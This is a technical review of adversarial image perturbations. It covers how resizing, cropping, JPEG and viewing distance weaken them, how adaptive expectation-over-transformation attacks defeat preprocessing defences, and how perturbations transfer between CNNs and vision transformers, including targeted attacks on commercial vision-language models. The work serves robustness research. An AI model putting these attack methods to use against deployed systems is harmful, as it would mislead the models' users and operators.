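A ViT's sensitivity to how a perturbation aligns with its patch grid seems to depend on training as well as architecture. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compared adversarial patches that covered one grid cell with patches centred where four cells meet. On an ordinarily trained DeiT-S, the aligned patches reached a much higher loss, although both kinds could fool the network on every image. An adversarially trained DeiT-S did not show this pattern.

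### What enlarging a crop adds

Many pipelines enlarge the crop to the network's input size, which also lowers the perturbation's frequency. Enlarging a 90-pixel crop to 224 pixels stretches it about 2.5 times, so an alternating pattern has a period of five pixels instead of two, and a 32-pixel wave has a period of 80. The network's filters still have the same width in pixels, so they respond to a coarser pattern than the one the attack computed. Linear interpolation also removes about two thirds of the alternating pattern's energy, and the crop discards 84 per cent of the image.

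Resizing changes the scale of both the photograph and the perturbation, but networks normally train on objects of many sizes. The attacker computes the perturbation at a single scale, unless they deliberately vary the image size during the attack.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) used crops of this size in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They averaged a ResNet-50's predictions over 30 random crops per image, which gave the correct label for 40 to 60 per cent of attacked images, compared with at most 76 per cent of clean ones. They attributed this to changes in the location and scale of the perturbation. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed location, scale and sharpness at once. Averaging 30 predictions may also have helped by itself, and they note that the network had trained on similar crops.

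### Changing position and scale separately

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, came closer to separating the causes. They took 500 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly and resized them to 330 by 330 pixels. To test position, they placed each image in a 331-by-331 frame, which leaves room for four placements. They computed the attack on three of them together and tried it on the fourth. To test scale, they computed the attack at 330 pixels and enlarged the result to 331. These are the accuracies of Inception-v3 before and after each change:

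| Attack | One-pixel shift | One-pixel enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10/255 | 34.5% → 38.8% | 36.4% → 51.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | 0.8% → 70.2% | 2.6% → 97.8% |
| DeepFool, l2 | 0.9% → 97.2% | 2.6% → 99.4% |

Misalignment alone defeated most of the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations. A one-pixel shift leaves every value in the perturbation unchanged, so a weaker perturbation can't explain the recovery in the shift column.

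Enlargement helped more than the shift for all three attacks, but the attacks in the shift test were designed to handle three placements, while those in the enlargement test were designed for only one size. The result therefore may not mean that weakening adds to the damage. A fair comparison would use the same attack in both tests.

Enlarging an image by one pixel shifts its contents. With linear interpolation, the left edge stays almost where it was, pixels in the middle fall halfway between two old ones, and the right edge moves by a full pixel. A perturbation that alternates in sign from one pixel to the next would be intact on the left, absent in the middle and reversed on the right. A wave 32 pixels long would hardly change anywhere.

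How much the table can show also depends on the attack. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that causes an error, so their perturbations may fail after almost any disturbance. In a separate test on 5,000 images, Xie and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, which leaves every pixel in place, and Inception-v3's accuracy under DeepFool rose from 0 to 79.4 per cent. DeepFool's failure after a shift is therefore weak evidence that misalignment in particular is the cause.

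Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the brightness change raised accuracy to only 34.5 per cent, about half the accuracy reached with the one-pixel shift, which is better evidence that position matters. FGSM, which uses its whole perturbation budget, lost little of its effect after a shift or a change in brightness. Xie and colleagues did not test PGD this way, so their results don't show how the multi-step attacks common in transfer research would compare.

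### Changes that appear or vanish after resizing

Aliasing can also help an attacker. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks that slightly change a large image so that it still looks the same at full size but turns into a different picture when a program shrinks it. Unlike a perturbation that resizing destroys, this change takes effect only after resizing. Attackers often have this opportunity because images are usually larger than a network's fixed input size, as *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) notes.

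These attacks exploit the resizing software itself. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Quiring and colleagues traced them in 2020 to the way downsampling interacts with convolution. If a kernel gives most of its weight to a few of the original pixels, changes to those pixels can dominate the smaller image. Area scaling, which averages over each block of pixels, appeared to resist the attacks.

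Cakiroglu and colleagues study the opposite effect, in which a visible difference disappears. They made pairs of images that have different correct answers to the same question but become identical, bit for bit, after a vision-language model's preprocessing. The alternating pattern shows roughly how this can happen. Adding it to an image changes many pixels, but averaging neighboring pixels in pairs gives the same result with or without it. Real resizers use more complicated weights and round their results, so images must be constructed more carefully to match exactly.

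Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed such pairs for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined. Even area scaling produced exact matches at the integer ratios where they could reproduce its arithmetic, so a kernel that resists image-scaling attacks can still erase a visible change completely. The experiments used specially constructed differences, so they don't measure how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation would disappear.

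### Different pipelines in practice

An attack's measured success depends on whether the experiment includes the target model's preprocessing. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies often fed perturbed images directly into the target model or only resized them to its input size. With each model's default resizing and cropping restored, the models appeared less vulnerable. Those results reflect the combined effect of weakening the perturbation, misaligning it and removing the image's edges.

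An attacker may not know how a commercial model preprocesses images. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred parts of this preprocessing from the answers of several vision-language models. GPT-4o appeared to resize every image to one fixed size, while Claude 3.7 appeared to adapt to the image's resolution, and the two seemed to use different patch sizes. Both models have since been superseded, but whenever pipelines differ, a perturbation made for a generic pipeline can reach one model stretched and another almost unchanged.

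Hu and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images at 8/255, using three ViTs as surrogates and counting an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the attacker's chosen class. A generic attack with random crops and flips succeeded on 78.5 per cent of images with GPT-4o and 13.5 per cent with Claude 3.7. Attacks that took the target model's pipeline into account reached 86.5 per cent on GPT-4o and 18.5 per cent on Claude 3.7. These attacks were also designed to fail on the other model, so the gains do not cleanly measure the benefit of matching the pipeline. But the gains of 8 and 5 points are much smaller than the 65-point gap between the two models under the generic attack, so most of that gap probably has causes other than resizing.

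## Whether preprocessing stops an attacker who expects it

In most tests of resizing and cropping, the attacker computes a perturbation without accounting for later changes to the image. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups measured how many perturbations failed under these conditions, and some proposed cropping, resizing or compression as a defence. Those defences did far worse once other researchers included the preprocessing in the attack.

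### Photographs, blur and compression

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed attacked ImageNet images, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures out of the photos and gave them to Inception-v3, the network they had attacked. An attack counted as successful if the network classified the image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The destruction rate is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images.

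| Budget | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Iterative, towards the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, seven out of eight FGSM perturbations survived being printed and photographed with a hand-held camera, although nobody had optimised them for either step. Iterative attacks survived less often at every perturbation size. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods exploit subtler patterns, which the camera is more likely to destroy.

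Another reason FGSM's one-step perturbations lasted better may be that they were larger. Kurakin and colleagues note that the iterative attacks did not always reach the edge of the budget. At a budget of 16/255, these attacks took 20 steps of 1/255. If the gradient at one colour value is positive in 13 steps and negative in seven, the value ends up only 6/255 from where it started, while FGSM moves it by the full 16/255.

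Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the test using only images on which the digital attack had worked and the network was at least 80 per cent confident in its answers. At 16/255, the destruction rate for FGSM fell to 5.1 per cent, but the rate for iterative FGSM rose to 60.0 per cent. Iterative perturbations that produced very high confidence on the original pixels were therefore more likely to fail when photographed. The researchers think these attacks gain the extra confidence from fine adjustments between pixels that the camera does not preserve.

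Simulated changes to 1,000 images, again at 16/255, gave a similar ranking. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the FGSM and iterative FGSM perturbations. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid more, including up to 80 or 90 per cent of the iterative ones.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) varied the size of the perturbation and kept the compression fixed at quality 75. They attacked OverFeat, an early CNN, with FGSM on the ImageNet validation images. On clean images, the network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 cut the probability of that label to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

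As a control, they took the changes JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added the result to the attacked image. The probability of the original label fell even further. The recovery at 1/255 therefore depended on the particular changes JPEG makes, and random noise of the same size would not have produced it.

Dziugaite and colleagues said they did not understand why JPEG reverses small perturbations, but rounding is a plausible reason. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step is 10 and a pattern is absent from the photograph. If the attack adds the pattern at strength 4, rounding removes it, but at strength 6, rounding raises it to 10. So compression can erase a small perturbation and leave a slightly larger one intact,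 or even strengthen it.

Removing fine detail may also help some architectures less than others. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found that plain ViTs gained little from defences that mainly remove high frequencies, unlike hybrid ViTs that also process local context. This agrees with Ortega Caro and colleagues' finding that perturbations for ViTs had more low-frequency energy than those for a CNN.

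### Viewing distance

A camera that moves away from an object shrinks the perturbation along with everything else. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested this with perturbed stop signs printed on A4 paper. They computed some of the perturbations on YOLO, a network that locates objects in a scene, and others on a traffic-sign classifier, then tested all of them on YOLO. L-BFGS is an attack that searches for a small change without a fixed limit per pixel. The FGSM budget was 51/255, which is very large. These are the destruction rates at two distances:

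| Perturbation computed on | Attack | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative FGSM | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | FGSM | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative FGSM | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

Greater distance weakened five of the six attacks but strengthened the FGSM attack computed on the classifier. Lu and colleagues think this is because the perturbations from the classifier were generally coarser, and so easier to see from far away. If so, each perturbation works best at a particular distance, and moving closer can weaken it as much as moving back.

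That explanation fits the arithmetic of resampling, but the sample behind it is tiny. The classifier half of the experiment used 30 signs, and from 1.5 metres YOLO detected only 30 per cent of them even without a perturbation, so the 22 per cent figure seems to mean two signs out of nine.

The study's title is more reassuring than its text. Lu and colleagues claimed only that the attacks of the time failed across a range of distances, and they left open whether a perturbation could work under most viewing conditions.

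### Random crops and random sizes as a defence

Guo and colleagues used this fragility as a defence by averaging a network's predictions over random crops, as in the test described earlier. They also tried image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs. In a harder test, they trained a separate network for each defence and gave the attacker access to that network but not to the preprocessing. The perturbation's l2 norm was 6 per cent of the image's, or roughly 8/255 per colour value for an image of medium brightness.

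| Accuracy | Random crops | Quilting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 39.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 30.5% |

Guo and colleagues expected the best defences to hold up against better-informed attackers too. They reasoned that quilting has no usable gradient, and that randomness forces the attacker to fool the network on a range of inputs at once.

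Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. Each image has 12,528 possible versions, and the defence lowers Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images by only 2.7 points. They tested it against an attacker who knew nothing about it, then against one who optimised over 21 of the possible versions together. The table shows the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 on images it had originally classified correctly.

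| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker optimises over 21 versions |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 81.3% |

In the left-hand column, random resizing appears to stop the two attacks that seek minimal changes almost completely. The right-hand column should have been a warning, because accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell by a third when the attacker knew just 21 of the 12,528 versions. Xie and colleagues used 5,000 images for the left-hand column and 500 for the right, so small differences mean little. They thought that attacking all 12,528 versions was computationally impossible and might never converge. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

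### Optimising for the average

An attacker does not have to process every version of an image. Expectation over transformations replaces the loss on one image with the average loss over a distribution $T$ of crops, sizes or other changes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random draws at each step:

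$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\, t_i(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Fresh draws at every step gradually cover the whole distribution, in the same way that training on small batches covers a large dataset.

Each gradient passes back through the transformation before it reaches the original pixels. A crop passes each gradient value back to the pixel it came from and gives the discarded pixels a gradient of zero. A resize that averages two neighbouring pixels gives both the same gradient, half that of the new pixel, so the attack never builds the alternating pattern that this resize would erase.

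Averaging gradients over several transformations also removes the patterns that raise the loss under some transformations and lower it under others. Suppose an image has two pixels and four possible crops, and the first pixel's gradients under those crops are 3, −2, 2 and −3, while the second pixel's gradient is always 1. The table shows how much a step with an l2 budget of 1 changes the loss.

| | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C | Crop D | Average |
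|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step computed on crop A alone | +3.2 | −1.6 | +2.2 | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| Step computed on the average gradient | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The attack on crop A puts 90 per cent of its energy into the first pixel, which has the larger gradient. Under crops B and D, the same perturbation helps the defender. The averaged attack leaves the first pixel unchanged and works on every crop, but on crop A it has less than a third of the effect of the attack designed for that crop. An attacker who wants a perturbation to survive preprocessing must accept a weaker effect on any single version of the image or use a larger perturbation budget.

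The same cancellation can make a perturbation smoother. Strides can make a network respond to a wave that stays fixed to the network's own pixel grid. If the attacker averages gradients over shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels, a wave with a period of two or four pixels cancels completely, while one with a period of eight keeps 65 per cent of its height and one with a period of 32 keeps 98 per cent. The average therefore favours low frequencies, although no term in the objective rewards them. If the network's response moved with the photograph instead, all four gradients would match and the fine pattern would survive the averaging.

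### Perturbations that survive a change of view

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method and used it for targeted attacks on Inception-v3. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, picked a random target class for each, and optimised a perturbation over random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They then tested each perturbed image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the network gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct label 0.9 per cent of the time. Without the perturbation, it gave the correct label 70.0 per cent of the time.

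They treated the rendering of a 3D object as one more transformation and optimised the object's surface colouring. Across 200 combinations of 3D model and target class, the network gave the target label in an average of 83.4 per cent of random views. They 3D-printed two of the objects in colour and photographed each 100 times from varied angles.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
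|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

This largely answers the question Lu and colleagues raised in the same month, at least for a classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. It does not show that such perturbations can be as faint as ordinary ones. Athalye and colleagues penalised visible colour difference instead of setting a fixed budget, so their results do not translate directly to a budget of 16/255. They report that withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. By their measure of colour difference, the solid objects needed about 100 times as much change as the flat images.

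### The defences under adaptive attack

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after learning how the defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, built such attacks against nine defences from a single conference, including those of Guo et al. and Xie et al. They found that seven of the nine relied on making gradients missing, wrong or random, and defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

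An attacker can use expectation over transformations against random crops. JPEG compression and quilting require another method because rounding and patch selection provide no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real preprocessing on the image, computes the gradient at the processed image, and applies that gradient to the original pixels as if the preprocessing had changed nothing. This works because these defences have to return an image close to the one they receive. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps. Quilting is also random, so the attacker combines both methods against it.

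Athalye and colleagues ran a targeted attack on 1,000 random ImageNet images and an Inception-v3. It succeeded on every image against the strongest defence they tested from Guo and colleagues, reducing accuracy to 0 per cent. The perturbation had 1 per cent of the image's l2 norm, the smallest size Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues give the corresponding root-mean-square change as 0.05 in their text and 0.005 in a table. The smaller value is more consistent with 1 per cent, since a typical image's colour values have a root mean square of around 0.5. It would mean a change of little more than 1/255 per value.

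The random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues also failed. They had reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, but a newer attack reduced it to 0.0 per cent at a budget of about 8/255. The newer attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten random trials. The older attack had been fitted to 21 fixed versions of the image and did not carry over to the rest. The newer one sampled new versions throughout the optimisation, which solved the seemingly impossible computational problem of accounting for the many random versions.

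Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on broken gradients, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255. This suggests that the attacks were not strong enough to defeat every defence, although the comparison mixes datasets and CIFAR-10 is easier than ImageNet.

### When the attacker's average is too noisy

Later defences used more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws several transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. Every attack averaged over random draws, so the attacks differed only in their gradients through the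 transformations.

The defence kept 52.3 per cent accuracy against the method from the original evaluation, which uses small neural networks to approximate most of the transformations. Accuracy fell to 36.5 per cent when the attacker treated the transformations as if they changed nothing, and to 25.2 per cent when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they exist.

For cropping, the original evaluation used stand-in networks that could move information by at most 11 pixels, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move it much further. So the evaluation had in effect attacked a blurry approximation of a crop. The exact gradient was available, since a crop only selects pixels.

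Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They used 33 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, colour changes, compression and geometric changes, and tuned their strengths automatically. They kept only versions with usable gradients, so that an attack could not fail for lack of a gradient. AutoAttack in the table is a standard set of four attacks for testing defences.

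| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack, averaged over transformations | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard expectation over transformations | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 6.3% | 29.9% |

An evaluation using only the standard method would have put the Imagenette defence's accuracy under attack at 70.8 per cent, more than ten times its accuracy under the best attack. AutoAttack was even less effective than the standard method, partly because it usually stops as soon as the network makes one mistake, and a randomised classifier may classify the same image correctly on another run.

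The stronger attack has the same goal as the standard one but estimates the gradient with less noise. It averages the network's raw scores over the random draws and then computes a loss, whereas the standard attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that label. A draw with $p = 0.99$ contributes 0.01, and one with $p$ close to 0 contributes nearly 1. The standard attack's gradient may therefore come mostly from draws that the network already misclassifies. A loss that is linear in the raw scores avoids this.

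The attack also gives more weight to gradients that pass through a ResNet's skip connections, which carry a signal past a group of layers unchanged, and it combines several kinds of momentum. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23 per cent, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51 per cent. Even the full attack took more than 1,000 steps before its progress levelled off.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe attacking a network behind a random transformation as a partial transfer attack. Such a network acts like a large family of networks, and the attacker computes the perturbation on some members in the hope of fooling the rest. The researchers took the extra weight on skip connections from research on transfer between models. However, three other transfer techniques they tried weakened the attack, so surviving random preprocessing and transferring to another network are similar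 but not identical problems.

The CIFAR-10 result is more mixed. Random transformations raised accuracy under attack from zero to 29.9 per cent, though a still stronger attack might remove that gain. They also lowered accuracy on clean images by 14 points. Ordinary adversarial training kept 45.3 per cent accuracy under attack with about the same clean accuracy, so random transformations are the worse choice.

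Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that random preprocessing becomes less effective as the network learns to make consistent predictions under it. A network that ignored crops would classify an attacked image the same way before and after cropping, so cropping would give no protection. Defenders usually train for this consistency, because otherwise random preprocessing lowers accuracy on clean images too much.

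### Fragile under which conditions

Averaging over sizes and crops when optimising a perturbation helped attackers greatly, and at a budget of about 8/255 it reduced the accuracy of a random-resizing defence to zero. This would not have worked if all small perturbations broke under resizing and cropping, so the fragility in the earlier experiments mainly affects perturbations optimised for one fixed pipeline. It is worst for attacks such as DeepFool that stop at the smallest change that works, while FGSM perturbations at 16/255 often still worked after being photographed, with no special preparation.

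Surviving more transformations can still require a larger perturbation budget, many more steps, or both. The attacker also needs to know roughly what range of sizes and crops the pipeline may use, though not the exact random draw. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be a stronger defense when the attacker lacks full information about the process. Most of the adaptive attacks also used the target network's own gradients. An attacker who has only a surrogate can average over crops just as easily, as Shaar and colleagues do, but that average reflects the surrogate's responses rather than the target's.

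Whether preprocessing works also depends on who acts last. Some artists add protective perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, to stop image generators from imitating their style, but an imitator can choose the preprocessing afterwards. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that simple steps such as upscaling seriously weakened popular protection tools.

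## How far perturbations transfer between architectures

Perturbations computed on a surrogate model fool the target model at widely varying rates. With a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, published success rates on a standard ViT range from 7.5 to 90.6 per cent, entirely because of the choice of attack. Success rates also vary with the surrogate, the direction of transfer and how researchers count successes.

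### Transfer among CNNs

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues studied transfer between CNNs trained on ImageNet. Untargeted perturbations often fooled other networks, but targeted ones mostly failed to make them predict the chosen label. Part of the reason is that a targeted attack must produce one specific label, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with any of the 999 wrong labels among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Targeted attacks transferred better when Liu and colleagues crafted them against several surrogate networks at once.

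*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested transfer between all 306 surrogate-target pairs of 18 ImageNet models. Most perturbations transferred mainly within the same model family, although those from VGG networks transferred more widely. All 18 models were CNNs, so a change of architecture could limit transfer even before ViTs existed.

### Between CNNs and vision transformers

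Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiTs), which are CNNs pretrained on a larger image collection. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack on the surrogate, and reported the highest of the three transfer rates. The table shows most of their ImageNet results at a perturbation budget of about 16/255, with surrogates in rows and targets in columns.

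| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 39.6% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 64.5% | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| ViT-L/16, 512 pixels | 28.0% | 43.4% | – | 34.3% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | 11.8% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 24.7% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
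| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 26.6% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Most perturbations transfer between closely related architectures. About nine in ten transfer between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, even though the first has 12 layers and the second has 24. The rate between the two ResNets is nearly as high. From the ResNets to the ViTs, it falls to between 19 and 27 per cent.

For other model pairs in the matrix, belonging to the same family predicts transfer poorly. Perturbations from BiT-50 fooled a larger BiT on only 24.9 per cent of images, while those from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50 on 55.3 per cent. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between families is usually low, but not always.

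Transfer also depends on direction. Perturbations made on the two ViTs that take 224-pixel images fooled the ResNets on 40 to 44 per cent of images, about twice the rate in the opposite direction. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found the same asymmetry with FGSM on a wider set of models. They suggest that ViTs rely less on fine, model-specific patterns, so an attack on a ViT has to use features that other models share.

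Differences in the target models' robustness could also explain part of the asymmetry. In white-box tests by Shao and colleagues, 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, reduced ViT-B/16 to 48.9 per cent accuracy and a ResNet-50 to 28.2 per cent, although the ResNet was slightly more accurate on clean images. If a ViT needs a larger perturbation when the attacker has its gradients, it will probably also need one when the attacker has only a surrogate's gradients.

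Although perturbations transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs, most images have perturbations within the usual budget that fool both. An attack that follows the gradient of one model usually fails to find them. Mahmood and colleagues also ran an attack that adds the gradients of a CNN and a ViT, weighting the ViT's gradient by its attention to each part of the image. They tested it on a defence that sends each image to ViT-L/16 or the larger BiT at random. By their calculation, a perturbation computed on the ViT alone would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. The combined attack succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time on ImageNet. This is the average of the two models' error rates, which therefore add up to 183.6 per cent, so at least 83.6 per cent of the images must fool both models.

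*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that the gradient's path through the surrogate can cause some of these misses. In a ViT, the gradient passes through both the patch features and the attention weights that combine them. Ignoring the path through the attention weights in a basic iterative attack on ViT-B/16 raised average success from 27.0 to 42.5 per cent on other ViTs and from 10.6 to 18.8 per cent on ordinary CNNs. The paper's full attack also updates only a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step and favours perturbations with a large l2 norm. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, its success rate averaged over four surrogates was 58.7 per cent on ViTs and 42.6 per cent on CNNs.

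Wei and colleagues conclude that transfer happens "even across very wide architectural gaps", but Mahmood and colleagues call transfer between families "remarkably low". Their figures are nearly the same. In one study, perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled the ResNet-50 on 44.0 per cent of images, and in the other, perturbations made on ViTs fooled CNNs on an average of 42.6 per cent. Both studies used almost the same perturbation budget and counted only images that the models had classified correctly. The two groups disagree mostly about whether to compare such a rate with zero or with the 90 per cent reached between closely related models.

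### Current rates from a ResNet-50

Attacks have improved a great deal since 2021. The table shows how often four pixel-space attacks fool each target model when the surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the budget is 16/255. The rates for I-FGSM (iterative FGSM) and OPS come from Wang and colleagues, and those for GI-FGSM and BFA from Shaar and colleagues. Each study used 1,000 images.

| Target model | I-FGSM | GI-FGSM | BFA | OPS |
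|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 65.0% | 94.1% | – |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 72.0% | 93.7% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 49.2% | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 38.3% | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 36.2% | 83.4% | 96.3% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 28.1% | 72.1% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 15.7% | 49.5% | 90.6% |

The first four target models are CNNs and the rest are transformers. The standard ViT is the hardest target for every attack, but the two groups overlap in how easily they are fooled. BFA fools Visformer, which combines convolution with attention, slightly more often than it fools Inception-v3. Swin limits attention to small windows, so its layers also work more locally than a standard ViT's.

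I-FGSM is the clearest example of a pixel-space attack that transfers poorly. It fools its own surrogate on 99.6 per cent of images but the ViT on only 7.5 per cent. One-step FGSM fools the surrogate on 49.2 per cent, the ViT on 11.9 per cent, and VGG-16, a different CNN, on 54.6 per cent. VGG-16 may also make more mistakes than the surrogate on clean images, which could explain some of the difference between them.

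The other three attacks are designed to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. GI-FGSM takes several large steps before the real attack starts, to give its momentum a better initial direction. BFA works on an intermediate layer to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other models are likely to share. OPS averages gradients over many altered versions of the image, made with transformations and random perturbations.

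In tests by Wang and colleagues, input diversity, which helps a perturbation survive resizing, also nearly doubled a momentum attack's success rate on the ViT, from 14.5 to 27.5 per cent of images. MEF, the best of the gradient-based attacks in their comparison, reached 68.4 per cent on the ViT by looking for regions where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. The idea is that a broad peak in the surrogate's loss is more likely than a narrow one to have a counterpart in another model.

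The OPS result is the strongest evidence against a general claim that pixel-space perturbations transfer poorly from CNNs to ViTs, but it comes from one benchmark. Attacks that average over many copies of an image also need much more computation than I-FGSM, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much they use. Shaar and colleagues' comparison with pixel-space methods leaves out OPS and MEF, two of the strongest.

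The two studies agree closely on the attacks they share. Wang and colleagues report rates of 18.9 per cent for GI-FGSM and 52.7 per cent for BFA on the ViT, each 3.2 points higher than Shaar and colleagues found. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone can produce differences of about that size.

### Changing the surrogate

Perturbations transferred better from a deeper surrogate in the tests by Shaar and colleagues. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 raised GI-FGSM's success rate on the ViT from 15.7 to 27.7 per cent and BFA's from 49.5 to 66.6 per cent. Between the two ResNets, GI-FGSM succeeded on 88.2 per cent of images when transferring from the ResNet-152 to the ResNet-50, and on 65.0 per cent when transferring from the ResNet-50 to the ResNet-152.

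BFA perturbations made on a VGG-16 surrogate transferred less consistently, fooling the ResNet-50 on 92.7 per cent of images but the ViT on only 30.4 per cent. The wide transfer that Su and colleagues observed from VGG networks may therefore apply mainly to other CNNs.

Using several surrogates can also make up for the weaknesses of one. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, using momentum and a simple combination of their outputs. The perturbations succeeded against the ViT on 32.2 per cent of images and against Swin on 65.3 per cent, compared with 14.5 and 28.1 per cent when the ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. None of the gradients came from a transformer, so some of what the four CNNs have in common must matter to transformers as well.

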